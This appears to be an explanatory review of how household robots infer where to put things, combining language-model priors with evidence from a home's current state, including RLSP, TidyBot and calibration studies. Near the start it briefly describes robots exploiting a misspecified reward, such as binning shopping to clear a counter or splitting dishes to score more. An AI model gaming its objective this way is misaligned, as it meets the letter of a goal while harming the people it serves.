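# Combining general common sense with one household's own preferences, as read from the state of the home

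## Two sources of information about what a household wants

A robot that puts things away in someone's home has to decide where each thing belongs, usually without being told. It can draw on two sources of information. One is what people generally do with such things, and a language model (a program trained to predict text from a very large body of writing) has learned much of this. The other is what the people in this home do, which shows in how they have arranged their belongings. The two often conflict. Researchers have studied these conflicts mainly through household tidying, where they can check a preference one object at a time.

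A household that stores its bread in the fridge is unusual, at least in Britain. In YouGov's *What's in your fridge?* (2012), 14% of 1,711 adults preferred to chill their bread, and YouGov's *Should you keep items like eggs and ketchup in the fridge?* found that people favoured keeping it out of the fridge by at least 41 points. The Quadram Institute's *What is the best way to store bread?* (2022) recommends an airtight container at room temperature, or the freezer, to delay staling. But bread also goes mouldy, and people who take ten days to finish a loaf may well prefer dry bread to mouldy bread. Or they may just like to keep the bread next to the butter, which 87% of the adults in the 2012 poll kept in the fridge.

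Someone comes home with the shopping and tells the robot to "put the groceries away". On the counter are a fresh loaf, a carton of eggs and a packet of crumpets, which nobody in this household has bought before. Half of last week's loaf is in the fridge. The instruction doesn't specify any locations, so the robot has to decide where to put the new loaf and the crumpets, and whether to leave the old half loaf in the fridge.

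### What the instruction leaves out

Engineers often express a robot's goal as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a numerical score to represent what a person wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) writes it as a weighted sum, r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s), where f(s) lists measurable features of the state s and θ holds one weight for each feature. If a designer only subtracts one point for each item left on the counter, every other feature has a weight of zero, and the robot gets the highest possible score even if it clears the counter by throwing the shopping in the bin.

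A designer can soon correct a single mistake in a robot's instructions, but the general problem is hard to avoid. The designer has to specify what the robot should do and also, as Shah and colleagues put it, the "much larger space of what not to do". People forget most of the second part because their homes already satisfy it. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in the early decades of AI research. The frame problem arises because a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

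*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served, with earlier points worth more than later ones. This rewards speed but not cleanliness, so the robot may track oil across the furniture or knock over the cabinet of wine bottles. It also rewards splitting dishes into smaller ones. Better motor control would not help with this, because the incentive comes from the reward function.

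General knowledge of how people live would fill many of these gaps, but it would cause a new problem in the kitchen where the bread is kept cold. A robot that follows common practice will put the fresh loaf on the counter or in the pantry, and if it takes "put away" to cover things already in the wrong place, it will move the old half loaf there too. The household then looks for its bread, puts it back, and finds it moved again the next day. Unlike in the case of the broken wine bottles, the robot here is pursuing something most people would endorse. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes people who keep things in view because they forget whatever they cannot see. A robot working from common sense would treat the things on such a person's worktop as clutter, and clearing them would take away the person's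 reminders.

Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that people have already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes will make things worse and doing nothing is often among the better options. But a blanket penalty on change also discourages the changes people ask for. In their example, a robot sent for coffee might buy a cup to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker. A household robot still has to put the groceries away, so it needs the option of abstention, which means deciding separately for each object whether to leave it where it is.

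In the room-tidying task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, the robot must return misplaced belongings and leave correctly placed ones undisturbed. The benchmark supplies a "household memory" that states where everything belongs. Real households seldom have such a document. As Collin and Ayub observe, household rules develop over time without anyone writing them down, so the robot has to infer them.

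### What people in general do

A population prior is a probability distribution over what people in general want or do, before one knows anything about this household. For bread in Britain, the 2012 poll suggests a probability of about 0.14 that a household keeps it in the fridge. The prior covers several places, and the less common ones can still have substantial probability. In a survey of 2,033 Australian households, Ananda, Pearson and Hughes (2025), in *Chilling the waste*, found that about 27% freeze bread straight after shopping.

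Few objects have been covered by polls, so researchers turn to a language-model prior, which is a population prior taken from a language model trained on text. It covers almost any object one can name, but it may be wrong about the population. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) warns that a model's predictions about where objects go can differ from where residents actually put them, and that a robot relying on those predictions may search less effectively.

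The great advantage of general expectations is that they cover things this home has never contained, such as crumpets, which plenty of other people have had. However, they include nothing about this home's own habits. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked people to sort the receptacles in a room (places where an object can be put, such as shelves, drawers or counters) by whether a given object belongs there. They count a placement as correct when more than half of the annotators chose it. That is a sensible standard for a test of common sense, but under it a placement that follows a habit only 14% of people share always counts as incorrect, even in a home that has that habit.

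How much this matters depends on the object. The annotators in Kant and colleagues' study agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which people keep in cabinets, on shelves, on counters and in refrigerators. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* uses the term "placement rigidity" for the difference between objects with a widely shared place and objects that move around. The prior for packaged food is visibly uncertain, which gives the robot a reason to look for other evidence. Bread is harder, because the prior fairly strongly favors one place and this household keeps its bread somewhere else.

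People can have ordinary reasons for keeping something in an unusual place. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) propose four considerations that guide people when they arrange a room, which they checked with a questionnaire given to 63 participants. People put things where they fit the space, where they can easily reach what they use often, beside other things used for the same task (such as bread beside the butter), and where most people would expect to find them. Only the last consideration is about what other people do. The other three depend on the room, the routine and what the household uses together, so two people who reason in much the same way can end up keeping mugs by the kettle in one home and in a cabinet in another.

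### What the home itself shows

Household evidence is anything observed about one particular home. Most of it consists of arrangements, which are sets of object and place pairs that describe where things are at one moment. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) writes an arrangement as A = {(x, s)}, where x is an object and s is the surface that holds it. The kitchen in the example contributes pairs such as (half loaf, fridge shelf) and (eggs, counter). These pairs don't directly record ownership, emotional value or the special uses people have for particular objects, all of which *EgoAsk* (2026) lists among the things a home robot may need to learn.

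Unlike general expectations, evidence from a household is about the people who live there, but there is little of it, some of it reflects accident rather than preference, and it doesn't cover items not yet seen in the home, such as a crumpet. Systems obtain this evidence in three forms, each with its own problems.

The easiest evidence to collect is a single snapshot of the home when the robot arrives. In state-based inference, the robot works out what people want from the condition in which their past actions left the environment. The method relies on signs of effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov use the example of a basket of apples near an apple tree, from which a robot can conclude that someone wants apples harvested, since apples do not get into baskets unaided. Dust on a vase supports no such conclusion, because dust settles whatever the owner wants. The half loaf is more like the apples,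 because somebody put it in the fridge. But a guest may have left one loaf on one day, and Collin and Ayub stress that real rooms already contain placement errors. A snapshot can also miss a preference, since the robot would have seen no loaf if it had arrived a day after the household finished its bread.

A history of earlier arrangements helps identify accidents, since a guest's mistake is unlikely to recur every week. It also shows whether an object is put away or in use, which a single snapshot cannot. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) includes a sample log of one person's morning in which the milk moves from the fridge to the table at 08:20 and back at 08:40. A robot that photographed the kitchen at 08:30 would find the milk on the table and might conclude that it belongs there.

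History is also an imperfect guide, because the household's habits may have changed and people aren't fully consistent. Ramachandruni and Chernova had online workers arrange several sets of objects in the same space, then compared the fridge arrangements with ones generated from fixed rules. The workers' arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next. In one of their illustrations, a user puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times but ultimately wants it next to the bread, with the other sandwich things. The robot therefore needs to know where the bread is now, as well as the history, to choose the right shelf. For this reason, Collin and Ayub treat history and the current scene as complementary.

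The remaining form is a set of examples that the user gives deliberately. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) ask a person for a few placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. These go into a language model's prompt as few-shot examples. The model condenses them into a placement rule, a general statement of a household's habit that also covers objects not yet seen. In this case, the rule is that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. Deliberate examples include few accidental placements, because the user means each of them, but they take some effort to give, so there will never be many.

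A handful of examples also may not show which rule a household follows. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which studies how a robot should load a refrigerator, stresses that several different preferences can explain the same behaviour. Keeping bread in the fridge fits a rule about bread, a rule about baked goods, and a rule about anything that grows mould. Crumpets would go in the fridge under the second and third rules, but might not under a strict reading of the first. Crackers would go in under the second but not the third. If the robot has only seen where the bread goes, it can't tell which rule is right from that personal evidence alone, and has to fall back on the other source, a general sense of which groupings people find natural.

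### Putting the two together

In probability theory, the prior is the probability of each hypothesis about the household before the robot has looked. It is low for "they keep their bread in the fridge". The likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis were true. Half a loaf in the fridge is quite probable if the household stores bread there, and improbable but possible if it uses a bread bin. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one.

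Papers use the word "prior" in different senses. Ramachandruni and Chernova's "prior scene context" consists of earlier observations of the user, so it is household evidence, not a prior in the statistical sense. The "preference prior" of Wang and colleagues already incorporates the user's demonstrations, so it is a posterior relative to what people in general do, although it serves as the starting point when their robot then asks the user questions.

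Shah and colleagues set out state-based inference in 2019, in small simulated worlds. In 2022, Kant and colleagues posed the problem of tidying without instructions and used a language model to supply the common sense it requires. In 2023, Wu and colleagues turned to personalisation from a few examples. Since 2024, beginning with Wang and colleagues, systems built on language models have combined a household's past behaviour with its current scene. Ramachandruni and Chernova say an older method by Brawner and Littman also used both, though it could not handle unseen objects. Collin and Ayub have since added abstention, and their system uses the language model only when a small model trained on the one household has low confidence.

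## What a language model knows about where things usually go

To act on common practice, a robot needs a score for each place an object might go. Researchers can get these scores from a language model in several ways, and different methods can produce quite different scores.

### Scoring places with a language model

Kant and colleagues, whose simulated robot tidies a house without instructions, estimate two probabilities and multiply them:

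P(receptacle, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(receptacle | object, room)

The score takes the room into account because a plate belongs on a kitchen counter but not on a bathroom counter. Suppose a model gives crumpets a 0.9 probability of belonging in the kitchen and, if they are in the kitchen, a 0.5 probability of belonging in the cupboard. The kitchen cupboard then scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The robot scores every other place the same way and picks the highest-scoring one.

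To get the probabilities, Kant and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. In their simplest method, they gave it a sentence like "in the kitchen, usually you put crumpets in the ___" and ranked the receptacles by how probable each was as the missing word. Their other method added human data. RoBERTa converts each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for phrases with similar uses. Kant and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to adjust the embeddings so that an object in a room has an embedding close to that of the receptacle people ranked best for it. They then scored each receptacle by how close its embedding was to the object's.

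The human data came from 372 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who spent 1,633 hours on the task. Each worker saw an object and a room, and sorted the room's receptacles into places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it ends up in a messy one, and places where nobody would expect it. The study covered 268 object categories and 17 room types, and 10 workers judged each object-room pair. The workers had to assume that packaged food was unopened, so their answers may not apply to opened packages.

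The table shows the scores on kinds of object that were not in the network's training data, such as fruit, tools and toys. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 if every place that most workers called correct ranks above all others, and falls as wrong places move up the list.

| Method | Ranking receptacles | Ranking rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human placements, over RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.65 |
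| Same training, over GloVe (older word embeddings) | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Random order | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa filling in the blank, no training | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Having RoBERTa fill in the blank did slightly worse than putting the receptacles in random order. Training on human placements raised RoBERTa's score to 0.81 and the score of GloVe, a much simpler model, to 0.76. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the placements, and a little from the better language model. The gains on rooms were small, and random order already does well there because many rooms contain at least one acceptable place for a given object.

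A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a tidy house. When the simulated robot had a complete map of the house and the workers' votes, it placed every object correctly. When the trained network's ranking replaced the votes, the robot succeeded with 32% of unfamiliar objects, partly because it also had to judge which objects were out of place.

If examples of where people put things matter most, a robot could learn from furnished rooms more than from text. *TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) took this approach with 20 simulated houses. The system detects objects that look out of place, then predicts what each should rest on using a memory of how objects were positioned relative to one another in five of the houses. This can capture distinctions that the word "lamp" leaves out, such as that tall lamps often stand on the floor and short ones on bedside tables. Human judges preferred the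 resulting rooms to those tidied by versions of the system with parts removed. However, the system learned the conventions of the people who furnished the simulator, who may not be typical householders.

### Newer models in real kitchens

RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) ran a newer and rather harder test in *Break Out the Silverware*. They collected 100 examples from 74 people's kitchens, each with a photograph, an item, and the drawer or cupboard where that household kept it. The average photograph showed about 19 containers, and a random guess was right 6% of the time.

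A program described the containers in words (narrow and tall, above the countertop, near the sink) and asked a language model to choose one. GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each picked the right container 23% of the time, while three human annotators were right 27%, 36% and 38% of the time. With only 100 examples, the gap between the models and the weakest annotator could easily be due to chance.

Other models did far worse when they had to draw a box around the right container in the photograph. GPT-4o scored 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1%. But a model that knows where people keep screwdrivers would still fail this test if it couldn't draw the box in the right place, so I put little weight on these scores as evidence about common sense.

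Newer models have replaced all of these, and a current one may well do better. It probably won't do much better, because people who have used kitchens all their lives were wrong more than 60% of the time. The task is hard mostly because kitchens differ so much.

### How far people agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

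κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. By the usual convention, values from about 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair" and 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate". About 90% of Kant and colleagues' data fell in these two bands, even after they kept only the eight most consistent of every ten annotations. Some of the disagreement was about where things end up in a messy house, which matters less to a robot that is tidying up. But Levi Richter and colleagues asked only where an item would be stored, and their annotators agreed no better, with a kappa of 0.35 on a large set of public kitchen photographs and 0.37 on the participants' own kitchens. Agreement varied by item, with a kappa of 0.49 for bottle openers and 0.27 for Tupperware.

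This disagreement limits what any population prior can achieve. Let q(r) be the share of households for which place r is right for some object. A robot that knows only about people in general has no grounds to treat households differently, so it picks the same place r in every home and is right in a share q(r) of them. Its best choice is the place with the largest q(r). For bread in Britain, where 14% of people prefer the fridge, a robot that never chills bread is right for at most 86% of them. A better language model can bring the robot closer to this limit, but the robot needs information about the particular household to exceed it.

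Kant and colleagues' data provide a rough estimate of the limit across many objects. When their simulated robot used crowd workers' votes to put every object where a majority approved, an average of only 64% to 65% of the workers agreed with each placement. The true limit could be higher, because crowd workers are sometimes careless, or lower, because people may accept a place as reasonable without keeping their own things there. The scores in Levi Richter and colleagues' kitchens, where only the household's actual container counted as correct, suggest that the second effect can be large.

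### Getting probabilities out of a current model

A robot can choose a place from a ranking alone, but it needs probabilities to combine general expectations with evidence from the home, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities. A model that ranks the fridge below the bread bin might give the fridge a probability of 0.3 or 0.003, and the robot should respond very differently to the half loaf in each case.

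The most direct method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can list the places as lettered options, read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the answer, and rescale them to sum to one. This takes only one query, but not every provider reveals the probabilities.

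Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability is p and there are n answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so with 100 answers, the estimate of a probability of 0.14 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the model answers straight away, at the standard sampling temperature, the proportions approach the token probabilities. If it reasons first, they also average over different lines of reasoning.

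What a language model answers about where things go depends on how the question is worded. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) includes a prompt in which GPT-4o receives a description of what a robot has just seen and has to choose the object's most likely location. That is fine for deciding where to look next, but it doesn't show how common the other locations are. Someone who knew that 14% of households keep their bread in the fridge would never name the fridge as the most likely place, however often they were asked. Recovering the 14% requires asking about a randomly chosen household.

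One can also ask the model to state the percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared this with the other approaches in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* and called token probabilities "highly un-calibrated". They found that models could often describe a distribution of human answers better than they could reproduce it by sampling, a difference they call the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated percentages for this reason.

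The choice of method still affects the results from recent models. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a coefficient to the way GPT-5.2 transforms probabilities. The coefficient was about 1.06 using the probabilities the model stated and 0.80 using its token probabilities. The check covered only 30 difficult science questions, but a robot's designer should not assume the two methods are interchangeable.

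### Eliciting a prior by iteration

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used a less direct method, which psychologists had developed for people. In one example, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, a program drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again about a man of that age. They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as samples from the model's prior over lifespans.

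To see why this might work, call the lifespan h and the age d, and suppose h already follows the prior p(h). The program draws d from p(d | h), so the pair follows p(h)p(d | h), which equals p(d)p(h | d). If the model then draws a new lifespan from its posterior p(h | d), the new lifespan also follows p(h). The process therefore leaves the prior distribution unchanged, and under fairly mild conditions the chains converge to it from any starting point.

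The results resembled priors that psychologists had obtained from people, although for several tasks Zhu and Griffiths could only compare the graphs by eye. They also tested whether the priors helped predict GPT-4's other judgments about cause and effect. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, compared with 0.85 under a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, respectively.

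The argument assumes that the model samples from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) gives an example where it doesn't. In Zhu and Griffiths' coin task, GPT-4 is given the number of heads in ten flips, predicts the proportion of heads in future flips, and is then given the result of ten new flips drawn with that proportion. The chains of predictions ended up near all heads or all tails, as if the model's prior put most of its weight on completely biased coins.

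Cui and Yu point out that a model with no such expectation would give the same result if it just repeated the proportion it had last seen. After seven heads in ten flips, it would predict 70% heads. The next ten flips might give eight, so the proportion changes from round to round until it reaches zero or ten heads, and then it stays there. The average across chains remains the same throughout, so 70% of the chains that start at seven heads end at all heads. Cui and Yu call this outcome a "false prior".

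They suggest starting the chains from different values and checking whether they end at the same value. GPT-4o mini failed this check on coins, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with its chains settling around one half. Every model they tried passed on lifespans. So even if a model passes on one question, the method may give misleading results on another.

One could adapt this method to bread by telling a model where someone saw a loaf, asking where that household stores its bread, and drawing a new sighting based on the answer. The designer would have to specify how often a loaf that is stored in the fridge would be seen on the counter. If the model always named the place of the last sighting, the chains would reflect the designer's assumptions about sightings rather than where people keep bread.

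### Poor calibration and too little spread

A prior is calibrated if the places it gives a probability of 0.14 are right in about 14% of homes. Checking this requires data on where people keep things. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* asked 200 adults which rooms they keep each of 15 everyday objects in, and how fixed each object's place is.

The broadest recent measurements are of other kinds of behaviour. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting how people play economic games and answer personality questionnaires. It measured how far the predicted answers would have to shift to reproduce the human ones. Even for the best model on each task, this distance was on average 4.6 times the variation between random samples of the people themselves.

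Much of the problem is that the models' answers vary too little. The standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's answers was only 53% of that of human answers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their averages were more accurate, and Opus 5's was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the human mean.

We can't be confident that these figures apply to kitchens, but they show how serious the fault could be. If a model shrank the spread of answers about bread by the same amounts, the 14% of people who prefer the fridge would become about 3.5% to 6%. The household's own evidence would then have to be two to five times as strong for the robot to infer that the bread belongs there.

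Researchers often attribute this lack of variety to the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and several earlier studies found that such fine-tuning reduces variety. *BehaviorBench* doesn't isolate this cause, but it shows that further training can restore some of the variety. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reproduced 93% of the human standard deviation, though it ranked 18th of 20 at predicting individuals. When Huang, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on varied behavioural data, the models' match to human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, and their predictions about individuals improved by 4% to 12%. As with RoBERTa and the receptacles, training on data about what people do made a large difference.

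### Whose habits the prior describes

Different models can also give different priors. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to assign probabilities to 300 options, mostly destination airports, but also restaurants and kitchen products. Each model's own answers were fairly consistent. The options it rated most probable settled after a few repetitions, but the improbable ones kept changing. This is a problem for a household robot, because an unusual habit like chilling bread is one of the improbable options.

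Different models agreed with each other much less. Two versions of Llama, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, named the same top destination for only 30% of the imaginary travellers. Huang, Diggans and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. Their data support this well for models of very different sizes, but the difference between the two larger Llamas was about as large as the effect of changing the traveller's age in the prompt. They had no human data to show which model was closest to the truth. A kitchen also offers far fewer than 300 options.

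One difficulty is that people in different countries keep things in different places. A language model's prior is roughly a weighted average of different populations' habits, and the weights depend partly on how much each population has written, not on how many households it contains. The prior therefore probably gives too much weight to the habits of people who write a great deal in English.

A robot usually knows which country it is in, and its designer can put this in the prompt, but it is unclear how much this helps. Huang, Diggans and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. Argyle and colleagues gave a model people's social backgrounds, and its answers correlated with those of the matching groups. But Santurkar and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between models' opinions and those of American demographic groups, even when they told the model which group to represent. Both studies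 concern survey answers, and neither shows how well a current model would distinguish a British kitchen from an Australian one.

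## What the present state of a home reveals about past choices

A robot learns little about the household it works for from knowing which country it is in. It can learn more by inferring the household's preferences from the state of the home (state-based inference), which it can start doing on its first day without asking anyone.

Shah and colleagues call their method for this Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. The robot considers different things a person might want, works out how they would probably have behaved in each case, and calculates how likely that behaviour was to leave the home as it is now. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have knocked it over by now, so the robot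 should go around it.

### How the inference works

The reward is again a weighted sum of features, r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s). In the vase room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and, for each door, whether they are at it. The robot knows these features and how the room responds to every action, but not the weights θ.

Shah and colleagues assume that Alice chooses better actions more often, but not always. In state s at time t, she takes action a with probability

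π_t(a | s, θ) = exp(Q_t(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_t(s, a′; θ))

An action's Q is roughly the total reward she can expect if she takes it now and keeps acting the same way afterward. When two actions have the same Q, she is equally likely to take either. If one has a Q higher by 1, she takes it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, more than 99% of the time.

If the robot had watched Alice, it could multiply the probabilities of each thing she did. It has only seen the final state, s₀, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

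p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) ∏ π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀, and the product covers the T steps of each sequence. The first factor is the probability of the starting state s₋T, and the last is the probability that an action has a given effect. The result is the likelihood of the observed state if Alice's preferences were θ.

Suppose Alice either cares about a vase and always avoids it, or is indifferent and has a 1/2 chance of breaking it on each trip. A trip that leaves the vase intact has probability 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so each such trip doubles the odds that she cares. If the odds were even at the start, three such trips raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

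More generally, if an indifferent person would break the vase with probability b on each trip, n trips without an accident multiply the odds by 1/(1 − b)ⁿ. Doubling the odds takes about 69 trips when b is 1%, and no number of trips changes them when b is zero.

With many features, the robot can't try every possible set of weights. RLSP starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, using the gradient, which is the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest:

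∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(history | θ)

At each step, the algorithm considers the histories that end in the observed state, favoring those that are more probable under its current guess about Alice's preferences. It compares the features Alice encounters in each history with those it would expect her to encounter if the guess were right. It then raises the weights of features that were more common than expected and lowers the others. If the current guess is that Alice doesn't mind breaking vases, the algorithm expects her to break some. But nobody can mend a vase in this room, so no history that ends with the vase intact includes a broken one, and the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases.

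The algorithm can include a prior over θ at the same step by adding the gradient of ln p(θ) to the gradient above. It then searches for the weights that are most probable given both the prior and the observed state. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which makes large weights improbable but contains no information about what people usually want. A prior taken from a language model could replace it.

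RLSP produces a single best set of weights. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole posterior, which would let the robot identify the features it was unsure about and ask Alice about them. Early trials were slower and noisier, so they did not pursue it further.

### Tests in five small worlds

A robot that follows only the inferred reward will often do nothing, because the method tends to rate the state Alice left behind as the best one. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a deliberately incomplete instruction as well, and added the two sets of weights:

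θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Here θ_spec represents the instruction and λ is its weight. λ was tuned for each method tested, so the results show what the methods can do with a well-chosen trade-off, but a robot in a real home would have to work without that tuning.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares RLSP with three baselines. The first only follows the instruction. The second also penalizes any change to the features the robot found on arrival. The third, relative reachability, follows the instruction but instead penalizes making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. It penalizes breaking a vase because states with the vase intact can no longer be reached.

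| World | Instruction only | Penalty on change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction covers the train | Succeeds | Only if penalty is small | Only if penalty is small | Succeeds |
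| Batteries, instruction omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train world, the robot penalized for change breaks the train immediately because this keeps it where it was. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since the train would move around its track whatever Alice wanted.

In the apple and battery worlds, the robot has to do something, not just avoid damage. A basket that was empty when Alice started now holds two apples, and RLSP infers that she wants more apples there. In the battery world, one of two batteries is gone and the train is still running. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, so its robot uses the remaining battery to keep it going, whereas the two penalties treat using up a battery as damage.

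RLSP inferred some wrong weights even in tests where the robot behaved well. It inferred that Alice dislikes batteries as well as that she wants the train to run, because either would explain the missing battery about equally well. In the vase room, it inferred that she slightly likes carpets, because most routes to her door cross one. A robot that used the same weights in another room might go out of its way to walk on the carpet, or throw the batteries out.

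### The vase that was never at risk

RLSP fails in the last world because the vase would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it. The robot knows that she started in the bottom left corner, and no sensible route from there to her goal goes near the vase, so b in the earlier formula is about zero. RLSP therefore gives the vase almost no weight, and the robot walks straight through it on the way to its own goal.

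This limit would matter in a real home. A robot can learn little from unbroken good china in a cupboard nobody has opened in years, yet such things are often the ones people would most mind losing. Both penalties protect the far-away vase because they apply even without evidence that anyone cares about it, and common sense would protect it too.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the tests without giving the robot Alice's starting position, it did better in this world. It treated every starting state as equally likely, so Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. The robot therefore took the unbroken vase as evidence of her preferences and avoided it. This result was lucky, because the evidence came from trips that Alice never made.

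In the other worlds, not knowing the starting state weakened the evidence. The penalty on broken vases shrank because many of the possible starting positions gave Alice no chance to break one. The weight on apples shrank too, since the basket might already have held an apple or two. But the mistaken liking for carpets disappeared. The robot still behaved well in all of these worlds, so the method doesn't seem to need a carefully chosen distribution over starting states, at least in rooms this small.

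### How long people have been there

The robot also needs a value for T, the number of steps Alice has taken. If it assumes too few, it learns little, because one or two steps could be part of almost any plan. If it assumes too many, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is better evidence that Alice is being careful. But it gets worse at inferring what Alice wants done. For example, if she has collected two apples and the robot assumes she has taken 100 steps, it will conclude that she isn't very interested in apples.

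The same would happen with a household that moved in last week and has hung one picture. A robot that assumed they had lived there for ten years would conclude that they don't much like pictures.

Shah and colleagues report that a wrong T makes performance fall gradually, at worst to the level of a robot that only follows the instruction. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which builds on RLSP, calls the method "highly sensitive" to T. These assessments are compatible because, in the apple and battery worlds, a wrong T can remove most of the method's benefit but leaves the robot no worse off than without it. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside their grid worlds, because people make long plans and a robot that sees only part of a plan might infer bad rewards.

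The inferred preferences also conflict with the instruction, and a better estimate of T would not fix this. The inferred weights mostly favour leaving things as they are, while people give instructions because they want something changed. Shah and colleagues tried replacing the sum of the two rewards with a prior centred on the instruction, which looks more Bayesian. It worked about equally well, but they point out that its premise is wrong, because Alice asks for what she doesn't already have, so her instruction will differ predictably from what she has been pursuing. They suggest separating the task Alice was doing from the conditions she maintained throughout, such as not breaking vases, and carrying over only the conditions. This would also keep the robot from picking apples when she has asked for something else.

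### An arrangement as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the state of a home as one of many kinds of choice from which a robot can learn. When a person corrects a robot's movement, gives it an instruction or switches it off, they choose one option over others, and they are more likely to choose options with a higher reward. Somebody who lines up the shoes by the front door has also made a choice, even if they weren't trying to communicate anything. The options here are all the states the home could have been in:

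P(s | r) = exp(β R̄(s)) / Σ_s′ exp(β R̄(s′))

R̄(s) is the average reward of the histories that end in state s, and β represents how reliably the person picks the better option.

This is close to RLSP, but the two can give different results because RLSP adds up the probabilities of the histories, whereas this formula averages their rewards first. Suppose two histories lead to state A, with total rewards of 4 and 0, and two lead to state B, with rewards of 2 each. Both averages are 2, so A and B are equally likely under Jeon and colleagues' formula. Under RLSP, if actions have certain effects, A is nearly four times as likely, because e⁴ + e⁰ is about 55.6 and e² + e² is about 14.8. RLSP seems more realistic here, because Alice could have reached A by a very good route, and a bad route she would hardly ever have taken shouldn't make A less likely.

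Jeon and colleagues' approach has the advantage of putting different kinds of evidence in the same form. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. For example, it could combine evidence from the half loaf it found in the fridge with evidence from the household's reaction when it puts the new loaf somewhere else.

However, the robot has to know what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get them wrong. If a household could keep its bread in five places and has no preference, it picks each with probability 1/5 under this model. Finding the loaf in the fridge can therefore raise the odds that the household prefers the fridge by at most a factor of five. If three of the other places were full at the time, the limit is a factor of two. If all four were full, the robot should learn nothing from the loaf's location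 about where the household prefers to keep bread.

### Simulating the past in larger worlds

RLSP has to account for every possible history, which is feasible only in very small worlds. A kitchen with 20 objects that could each be in 10 places has 10²⁰ possible arrangements, before counting the different orders in which people could have moved things.

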